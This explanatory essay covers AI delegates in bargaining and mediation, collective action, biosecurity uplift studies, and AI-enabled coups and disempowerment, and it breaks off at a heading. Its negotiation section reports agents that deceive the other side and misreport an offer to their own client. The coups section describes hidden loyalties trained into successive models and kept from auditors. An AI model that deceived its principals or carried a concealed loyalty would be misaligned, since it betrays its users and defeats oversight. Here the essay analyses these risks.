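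Better knowledge of preferences would make some old ideas practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described deferred acceptance, a way of matching people with places. In a job market, applicants first apply to their top choices. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This repeats until every applicant either has a place or has run out of choices. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got. The method requires everyone to rank all the options, which is impractical for a person facing thousands of jobs but might be easy for an AI agent that knew that person well.

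During a negotiation, each side's AI delegate would talk to a neutral AI mediator, which could hear secrets from both sides and search for deals that both would like. The delegates would then bring their clients a proposal and explain what it would take to get more. Software doesn't get tired or bored, so a delegate could hold many negotiations at once, or start haggling over a summer rental eighteen months ahead. It could also ask questions that are risky for its client to ask. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions, but if every applicant's delegate asks every lawful question, the employer can't infer anything from the question.

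If the parties later disagreed, an AI arbitrator could settle the dispute. In Forethought's proposal, both sides would agree in advance to the arbitrator's interpretation of the contract. If a dispute arose, it would collect the records, hear each party, explain its decision and release money held in escrow (by a third party until the deal is done). The loser could pay a small fee for a second look, or a larger one for a human reviewer, and could still go to court. This would make contracts worth signing even when they are too small to justify a lawsuit. Forethought thinks that current models can do simple versions of this but can't yet weigh conflicting evidence about events in the real world, and that nobody can yet verify that they are neutral. A similar system could confidentially monitor whether the parties were keeping their agreement, like an AI auditor between states.

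### What people still have reason to hide

A buyer and a seller with excellent AI delegates may still miss a deal that would benefit both, because the buyer gains by understating what the item is worth to him and the seller gains by overstating what it is worth to her. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no method of bargaining can always prevent this if both sides are free to walk away, nobody subsidises the deal, and neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile.

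Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own figure. A mediator could get honest reports from both by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value whenever the value was higher. Neither person's report would affect their own price, so neither would gain by lying. But the mediator would lose the difference on every trade, so he would need an average subsidy of 1/6 across all pairs, including those that don't trade. This equals the entire average gain from trade, and no other voluntary method that completes every worthwhile trade needs a smaller subsidy.

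Without a subsidy, the best workable method completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of the maximum of 1/6. The method misses seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades, but those are the trades with the smallest gains.

In one bargaining procedure, the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer offers less than the item is worth to them, and the seller asks for more than the least they would accept, because each will risk losing the deal to get better terms. On a scale from £0 to £100, in the best-known equilibrium, a buyer who values a bicycle at £60 would offer £48.33, and a seller who would part with it for £50 would ask for £58.33. They would not trade, although a sale at £55 would have left each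 of them £5 better off.

Faster negotiation would not make this sale happen. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes benefit from lying to the mediator, and hopes to make those cases rare or hard to recognise. Delegates might prove to each other what their clients had told them, but a client who knew this would have a reason to mislead his own delegate. An agent that inferred how much he valued things from years of purchases would be harder to fool, though he might not want that information to reach a seller's agent. Larger markets help more reliably, because when many people are buying and selling the same thing, one person's report has little effect on the price.

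The problem gets worse in larger groups if they have to agree to pay for something together. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, when anyone may refuse, the chance of providing a shared good can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the good is worth more than it costs. A person in a large group knows that his own answer probably won't decide whether the good is provided, so he risks little by claiming not to want it.

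Krier discusses a related case in which a developer needs every homeowner on a street to consent, and one may hold out for an absurd price. He proposes that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, software turns the answers into a single offer, and everyone gets the same price if the developer accepts. Krier argues that exaggerating this minimum would risk the deal without raising anyone's payment.

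Paying every homeowner the same price still seems to give the one who wants the most a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000, and the developer would pay up to £300,000 in total. The common price has to be at least £60,000, but the third homeowner can raise it to £90,000 by claiming to need that much. The developer could avoid this by naming a price before anybody answered, though he might set it too low. Krier would also tax owners on the prices they claim, so someone who demanded $10 million for his house would pay tax on $10 million. This could discourage exaggeration, but somebody would need the power to collect the tax.

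### Staying out of the group

Krier thinks that AI agents representing 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and solve the residents' collective action problem. Avinash Dixit and Olson explained in 2000 why people might still refuse to join, even if bargaining among those who joined was free and always succeeded.

In a version of their example, ten people each value a good at 3, and it costs 20. If they all join and share the cost equally, each pays 2 and gains 1. But seven people are enough to pay for it, since together they value it at 21. Someone who expects seven others to join gains 3 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining as the eighth.

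If exactly seven people join, none has a reason to leave, because everyone would then lose the good. But each of the seven gains only about 0.14, while each of the three outsiders gains 3, so everyone would rather be an outsider. Suppose nothing singles out the seven, and each person joins with the same probability. The only equilibrium of this kind, apart from nobody joining, has each person joining about 11% of the time. The ten people would then get the good about once in 44,000 attempts.

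The ten could agree to buy nothing unless everyone joined, which would remove the benefit of staying out. But if nine joined, they would each gain about 0.78 by going ahead without the tenth, who knows this. AI delegates that could not change their instructions might make the threat to buy nothing believable. This seems to be an advantage in a group of ten, but in a group of 10,000, one person who did not want the good could block it for everyone.

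Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts, which take people's money only if enough of them sign. Nobody risks paying for a project that too few others support, so the contract solves an assurance game. But someone who expects enough others to sign can still stay out.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays the signers a bonus if the contract fails. Suppose the contract requires all ten people to sign and pay 2.5 each, and promises every signer 0.2 if anyone refuses. A person who signs gains 0.5 if the other nine sign and 0.2 if any of them refuses, while a person who refuses gains nothing. So all ten sign, and the entrepreneur collects 25, buys the good for 20 and keeps 5.

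The contract works only if the entrepreneur knows roughly what people would pay. If one of the ten values the good at 1, he will refuse to sign, and the entrepreneur will owe the others 1.8. She could require only eight signatures, but then anyone who expected eight others to sign would do better not to. AI could improve her estimates and let her run thousands of small contracts cheaply. Forethought mentions this as a possible way to fund the search for groups that don't exist yet but that people would love to join.

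### Trials of AI mediators

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known trial of an AI mediator. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Participants in Britain privately wrote their opinions. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the most promising drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

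More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the AI's statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The margin is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators were not professionals. Participants only judged written statements and did not have to pay for anything, so the trial provides little evidence about free riding.

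*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that an AI mediator could instead clarify what a group disagrees about, to prepare for a vote or a negotiation. That would be more useful for bargaining than a statement vague enough for everyone to accept. Some critics dislike the emphasis on agreement altogether. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, thinks a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves.

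An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time, but a person who has not followed the discussion may feel less bound by what the representative accepted.

### Trials of AI negotiators

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what every colour was worth to them, and a trade could benefit both sides. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI coach commented on moves players had planned, and in a third players could let an AI delegate act for them.

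In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with access to delegates did about eight percentage points better, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. But the delegates' advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p rose from 0.033 to 0.10). Players had only a minute per turn, and the AI used about ten seconds of that, which may have favoured the delegate, whose moves players did not have to review. When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% the delegate.

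Delegates did not appear to exploit people who played for themselves. Trades that people proposed without help created more value in games with delegates than in other games. An earlier paper on the same kind of game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), found that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness, while statistical programs that maximised gains had many of their offers rejected. Such rejections could harm neighbours who must deal with each other again.

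In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

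The company also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or by Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People represented by Haiku got worse deals. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

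The clients did not seem to notice the difference between the models, and rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically whichever model had made them. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, and everyone in it was a volunteer from one AI company.

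In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated over consumer products, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. One agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. Hobbes would not have held the buyer to that price, because the agent had exceeded its authority. A modern court might enforce it if the agent appeared to have full authority.

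Bargaining outcomes may depend on the client's instructions as well as the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and depended partly on who had written the instructions. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls skill in writing instructions "machine fluency" and suggests that it could be a new source of inequality. Anthropic, by contrast, found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. The results may differ because Claude interviewed Anthropic's volunteers about what they wanted, so their skill in writing instructions mattered less.

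Letting an agent consult its client during a negotiation may help the client but make the agent less honest. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. When one agent could consult its client, that client's payout was 13.7% higher on average. The gains were largest in haggling over a price or dividing $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They were not significant in the two games where both players could benefit by swapping things they valued differently.

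Agents with a client to consult were about twice as likely to mislead or pressure the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. In 14% of games they misled or pressured their own client; one agent reported a $48 offer as $52. This behaviour did not improve their results. The clients were also language models, so real people might catch more of these lies or encourage them.

If better agents keep getting better prices, people may face a new prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a better agent costs $1 and moves the price by $2.50 in its client's favour. Someone who buys one gains $1.50 if the other side has not bought one. If the other side has, buying one reduces the loss from $2.50 to $1. Both therefore buy one, the price stays where it was, and each is $1 poorer. Easier applications create a similar problem in hiring, as Shahidi and colleagues note. Each applicant gains by having an agent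 apply for more jobs, but employers then get so many applications that they struggle to find the right person.

Krier expects competition to make good agents cheap, as it did with phones, and proposes vouchers for poorer people in the meantime. Shahidi and colleagues are less certain, because an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its client pays for. Inequality between clients would then be greatest in the most valuable deals. An agent that costs nothing to use may also not act solely in its client's interest if it belongs to the shop or platform it bargains with.

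### Cartels and shared mistakes

Cartels also face a collective action problem, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. AI tools that helped neighbours find each other, agree terms in private and check compliance would also help companies fix prices. Forethought warns that confidential versions of these tools could also help criminal gangs and people plotting a coup, who now take a risk whenever they approach a possible ally.

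Some collusion may not require an agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages or being told to collude, so a prosecutor would find no agreement between companies that used them. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the higher level.

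Forethought believes that the benefits of such tools probably outweigh these dangers, partly because the rest of society could use the tools to organise against plotters. Olson's theory gives some reason to doubt this. Three companies in a cartel can share the gains among themselves and quickly notice if one cheats, but each of their million customers would still prefer that somebody else pay for a campaign against the cartel. Easier communication alone may therefore help small groups more than large ones. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in some tools, such as AI systems that help a group reach decisions openly.

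Delegates from the same company may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a model tends to underweight the interests of people who express themselves badly. If a landlord's delegate, a tenant's delegate and the arbitrator all use that model, the tenant's appeal will probably fail for the same reason as his original case. A firm that makes such a mistake in one negotiation may repeat it in thousands. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes this point about procurement, where automation lets companies bargain with suppliers once too small to be worth the effort.

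### Deals that still need a court or a state

A deposit can enforce a small deal without a court, as when a lorry's agent pays before a barrier opens to let the lorry into a street. This fails when someone can gain more by cheating than he has deposited. A builder who would make £5,000 by abandoning a half-finished kitchen will not stay for £500 in escrow. A larger deposit could keep him there, but few people can lock up large sums for years. Krier accepts that a court must be able to make the lorry's owner pay if he refuses, and Forethought says that an AI arbitrator's rulings are useful only if courts uphold them or the contract enforces itself.

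The state also has to decide what people own before they can trade it. If a factory has the right to pollute, poor households may be unable to afford clean air however much they want it. If the households have the right to clean air, they may sell it cheaply because they need the money. Krier thinks the assignment of rights should start from the law built up over centuries, with any changes made through democratic politics.

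In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone has a right to everything, so people have no settled property rights to bargain from. Households could pay a factory £10,000 for clean air, and the factory could start the smoke again the next month and demand another £10,000. Easy bargaining would even encourage threats, since anyone could plan to make noise all night and have an AI agent ask the neighbours what they would pay to prevent it. People can bargain safely only if someone enforces their property rights and punishes extortion.

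Compulsion is often the easiest way to overcome free riding. For example, a council can buy a £10,000 filter by charging each of 1,000 households £10, and AI delegates could tell the council more about what residents want. Residents would still have a reason to exaggerate how much they value the filter, because someone who badly wanted it would pay only a thousandth of its cost. Some conflicts can't be settled by bargaining. Krier acknowledges that nobody can put a price on letting someone release a deadly pathogen, and he leaves it to the state to prevent the release.

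## AI, private violence and the power of rulers

In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only for as long as he can protect them. AI could upset this exchange in two ways. Private people might gain weapons against which no state could protect its subjects. A state can stop someone from releasing a deadly pathogen, for example, only if it learns of the plan in time. Machines might also replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose obedience a ruler needs.

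### Weapons that anyone could make

Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest still holds for individuals, since an assassin can kill a president. But a state survives the loss of its president, and an assassin can't destroy a city. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if one person could destroy a city.

Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would eventually discover it. A few people would then use it out of hatred, delusion or greed, destroying cities even though almost everyone wanted peace.

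Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out seriously illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

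He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause it and have an incentive to | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times as severe as ours |
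| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 2a is the Hobbesian trap with a deadlier first strike, and type 2b is free riding on a huge scale. Type 0 is bad luck, because even perfectly coordinated governments would have gone ahead. Type 1 is the one that threatens the sovereign's protection of his own subjects.

Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace mainly through fear of punishment, and some people don't fear it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the consequences. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. If police forces stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attempts, about eight cities would be lost. If a single successful attack could kill billions, the police would have to stop all 8,000. With a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them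 all is about 1 in 3,000.

Reducing the number of such people would help little. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would then prevent disaster only if the number needed is above 5,000, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom himself estimates that the risk would fall by 5% or 10%.

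Bostrom concludes that a general defence against type 1 would require police who can intercept people while they are still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. A state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else, so he thinks some cases would also require global governance strong enough to force it to do so. Policing within each state would not solve type 2a, for which governments would need something like a world enforcer.

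Such a system would also accuse innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000.

Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh this danger. But he worries that a government might have only days between a dangerous discovery and its first use. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but a later government could switch it on for other purposes. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too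 heavily on governance. His doubt about the trend matters most, because the case for universal surveillance depends on how strong the evidence is that such weapons are coming.

### Heavier surveillance or weaker states

AI might force a similar choice on societies long before anyone could destroy a city. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, compares AI to cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. Whether to wear them is a prisoner's dilemma, so everyone ends up with a pair even if they would all prefer a world without them. People could respond by caring less about privacy, lining their walls with lead, or creating an authority to inspect everybody's glasses.

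Hammond reads Hobbes as arguing that the more harm people can do each other, the more likely a society is to have either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He adopts the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives while state and society stay roughly in balance. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak can't protect anyone.

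He fears that AI will push countries out of the corridor on one side or the other. A government might use AI to watch everybody, or it might fail to adapt and leave security to private organisations. He expects the second outcome in countries such as the United States, where constitutional rights limit what officials may monitor but leave employers, landlords and airports much freer. In the third essay, neighbourhoods run their own drones and face-recognition cameras, and by the 2040s private cities scan arriving cars for weapons and test waste water for engineered pathogens.

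These private cities are like the small defensive groups that Hobbes thought could not provide lasting security. Hammond largely agrees, arguing that without dramatic technological change, competing private jurisdictions would be conquered or would merge until they became states again. His case for a weaker state therefore depends on AI making it cheap for small communities to defend themselves and settle disputes.

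Events have given him mixed support. He predicted that AI agents would spread across the internet like malware by 2027, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was somewhat similar, although OpenAI was running those agents itself. But US officials made AI companies suspend or delay models that year, so the state had not yet lost control of the industry. A country could also suffer both of the outcomes he fears if its government used private companies to watch people closely but did little to protect them.

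### Whether AI makes novices dangerous

Biology is the most closely studied route to private weapons of mass destruction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned some to have access to leading AI models, with the safety filters switched off, and the rest to have only the internet. The five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.

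Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and generally got further through the other procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

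This is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

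*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. This may have contributed to the poor results, along with the participants' lack of practical laboratory skills, which people can't learn from text. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the barrier that protected the public in 2025 may already have weakened.

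AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and at some laboratory-automation tasks.

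It is less clear how much practical skill an attacker needs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop people. The low completion rates in the trial suggest that basic skills are still hard to learn alone. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

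Developers have become more worried in the meantime. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the next level, which concerns new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, called for new tests and independent risk assessments.

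Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, expects AI to amplify people's existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The same article describes an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, in which a doctor and others consulted chatbots, though it is unclear whether the answers helped. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

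The evidence so far suggests that AI could make a small group with some trained members more dangerous, but it does not show that AI has made every individual a threat to the state. A threat from small groups still fits Hobbes's premise, which allowed for the weak joining forces.

### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also helps the people who prevent attacks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and that one start-up says its model can recognise engineered pathogens.

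Better defence can cancel out a large increase in attempted attacks. If 100 groups attempt an attack and the authorities stop 40%, 60 succeed. If AI leads 300 groups to try but also helps the authorities stop 80%, 60 still succeed. But an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a defender may have to test a vaccine, build a factory and persuade millions of people to take it. An attacker can also look for the one supplier that doesn't screen its orders.

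Bostrom and Hammond both want protective technology to develop faster than dangerous technology. That would be better than universal surveillance, because a vaccine or a clean air supply protects people without anyone having to monitor them. Bostrom adds that more limited measures could reduce biological risks, such as checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order. These measures would fail against a weapon made from ordinary kitchen supplies, but nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible.

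### Why rulers have needed the ruled

Hobbes understood that even a sovereign depends on other people. In his history of the English Civil War, one speaker suggests that an army can force people to obey the law, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" The speaker mentions the Ottoman sultan Osman II, whose own soldiers had killed him in 1622. David Hume made a similar point in 1741, writing that a tyrant might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinions.

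Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided who rules. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the special forces they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But such refusals often fail to stop a government. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and his troops entered the city under other commanders and did much of the shooting.

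Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. Hobbes used this dependence to reassure anyone who feared an absolute sovereign. In chapter 18 he writes that rulers gain nothing from weakening their subjects, "in whose vigor consisteth their own strength and glory". He adds in chapter 19 that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor. The sovereign therefore has a selfish reason to look after his subjects, even though they can't legally compel him to.

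Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and robots would break this dependence. He points to the samurai, whose skill with swords lost its value once conscripted peasants had rifles. Rifles made ordinary men more important in war, while robot soldiers would make them less important. A small elite might then need neither the people's labour nor their willingness to fight.

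### Three ways to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize control of a state. All three require AI well beyond today's, able to surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons design and military planning.

A leader might openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him. In one scenario, a country in a crisis with a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what the robots should do if the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots therefore obey him even when his orders are illegal, and they could help him stage a coup.

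One reply is that robots could be safer than soldiers, because their makers could train them to refuse every illegal order and test them beforehand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves expect strong pressure for AI systems to follow the law. But copies of one system would all make the same choice. If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 5% chance of obeying an illegal order, about 50 would obey. If 1,000 robots all ran one system, and there was a 5% chance that faulty training would make it obey, there would be a 5% chance that all 1,000 obeyed.

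The second route is a secret loyalty, of the kind that could also corrupt a world enforcer. The head of an AI company, for example, could tell the AI systems that do its research to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next until the company supplied the army. Such loyalties are technically plausible, because researchers have already trained models that behave harmfully only when a particular signal appears. But those researchers put the behaviour there deliberately and did not have to hide it from auditors. A plotter would have to keep the loyalty hidden through years of testing, and it might be lost or altered in later generations. He would have a better chance if his company's AI was far more advanced than the auditors' AI.

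In the third, a few people gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's. They might use it to design new weapons, hack and take over the army's robots, or plan an ordinary political takeover. They would not have to defeat the entire army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The main reply is that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That protects the public only if the lead stays short and rivals would use their AI to resist a coup. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might be enough to seize power.

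All three routes reduce the number of people who have to join the plot. A conspiracy of 20 is much less likely to leak than one of 200, and the same is true of secret AI projects. If the coup succeeded, strikes and protests would have less effect on a government whose workers were machines.

### The intelligence curse

A government might neglect its people even without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse in their 2025 essay series of that name. They compare it with the resource curse, in which some states rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens because their money comes from those resources. They argue that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have little reason to invest in people.

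Suppose a ruler cares only about revenue and taxes output at 40%. Schools and clinics cost him 10 per person and raise what each person produces from 50 to 100. He keeps 30 per person after paying for them and 20 if he provides nothing, so he builds them. If AI does most of the work, and schools and clinics add only 5 to each person's output, he would spend 10 to gain 2, so he closes them.

Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and still looks after its people. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its politicians had to share the money to win elections. Rich democracies also pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Supporting everyone might also become very cheap. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy produces now.

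These replies show that people can keep their share after they stop being useful, provided they keep their political power. Drago and Laine would answer that political power itself has depended on being useful. Norwegian voters could rely on officials and police who were fellow citizens to enforce election results. The curse is therefore most likely where institutions are already weak. Norway does not show how well strong institutions would hold up if machines also did the work of the police and the army.

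### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no ruler or AI system tried to take it from them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, these systems may become less responsive to human wishes. The changes could reinforce one another, for example if companies run by AI lobbied for laws that further reduced human oversight.

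This is a collective action problem. Suppose the owners of each of 100 companies gain 2 by replacing their human managers with AI, but each company that does so reduces people's influence, which leaves the owners of every company, including its own, 0.05 worse off. Replacing the managers gives a company's owners a net gain of 1.95, whatever the other companies do. If all 100 companies do it, each company's owners gain 2 but lose 5, a net loss of 3. Governments could face the same choice if they feared that cautious countries would fall behind.

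One reply is that AI systems which really served their users would warn them. People could then ask for help in organising a response, and could stop the process while they still had votes and owned the companies. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would notice, but a weaker one to the problem of acting together, since an honest adviser might tell each owner both that the trend was dangerous and that stopping alone would ruin him. Existing governments could require human managers by law, but one country's law would not bind its rivals.

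Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also harder to test than the other two. Their mechanism works through many small changes, and people have often handed tasks to machines without losing political power. A fall in workers' share of income, or laws that few people had read or debated, would be consistent with their argument, but both could have other causes.

### Locke's foxes and lions

Hobbes's readers worried about the power of rulers from the beginning. Hobbes answered in chapter 18 that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst a government can do to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also thought that limits on the sovereign would bring war back, because somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had exceeded them, and that person would be the real sovereign.

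John Locke replied to this kind of argument in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler for safety are like men who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions". He argued that a man is worse off under the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 men than under that of 100,000 separate people. An absolute monarch also remains in a state of nature with his subjects, because no judge has authority over both. Locke wanted a government limited by law, and thought the people could resist one that betrayed their trust.

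AI that helped small groups kill on a large scale would strengthen Hobbes's case for a powerful state. Locke compared the ruler with 100,000 separate individuals who could each do only limited harm. If one of those individuals could start a pandemic, living among them would no longer be clearly better than living under the ruler. Limits on searching homes and laboratories would also carry greater risks.

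AI that replaced soldiers and workers would undermine Hobbes's reassurance that a ruler who weakens his people weakens himself, because the ruler's strength would come from machines. The absolute ruler Locke feared could command the equivalent of 100,000 men without persuading any of them. Locke's remedy, resistance, would also be less effective, because it works mainly when soldiers change sides or people stop working. A follower of Locke would therefore need restraints to be in place before a ruler had an automated army.

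Neither argument is decisive, but a ruler's unchecked power seems harder to undo than private violence. A country can tighten its controls after a small attack, though not after one that kills most of its people. A population that has lost the power to refuse orders may never get another chance to restrain its ruler. The remedy for each danger can also worsen the other. In Bostrom's surveillance system, human officers decide what to do about a suspect, and they could refuse to act against a peaceful opponent of the government. Replacing them with AI would make the system cheaper and faster, but also more useful to a tyrant.

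### Checks on both dangers

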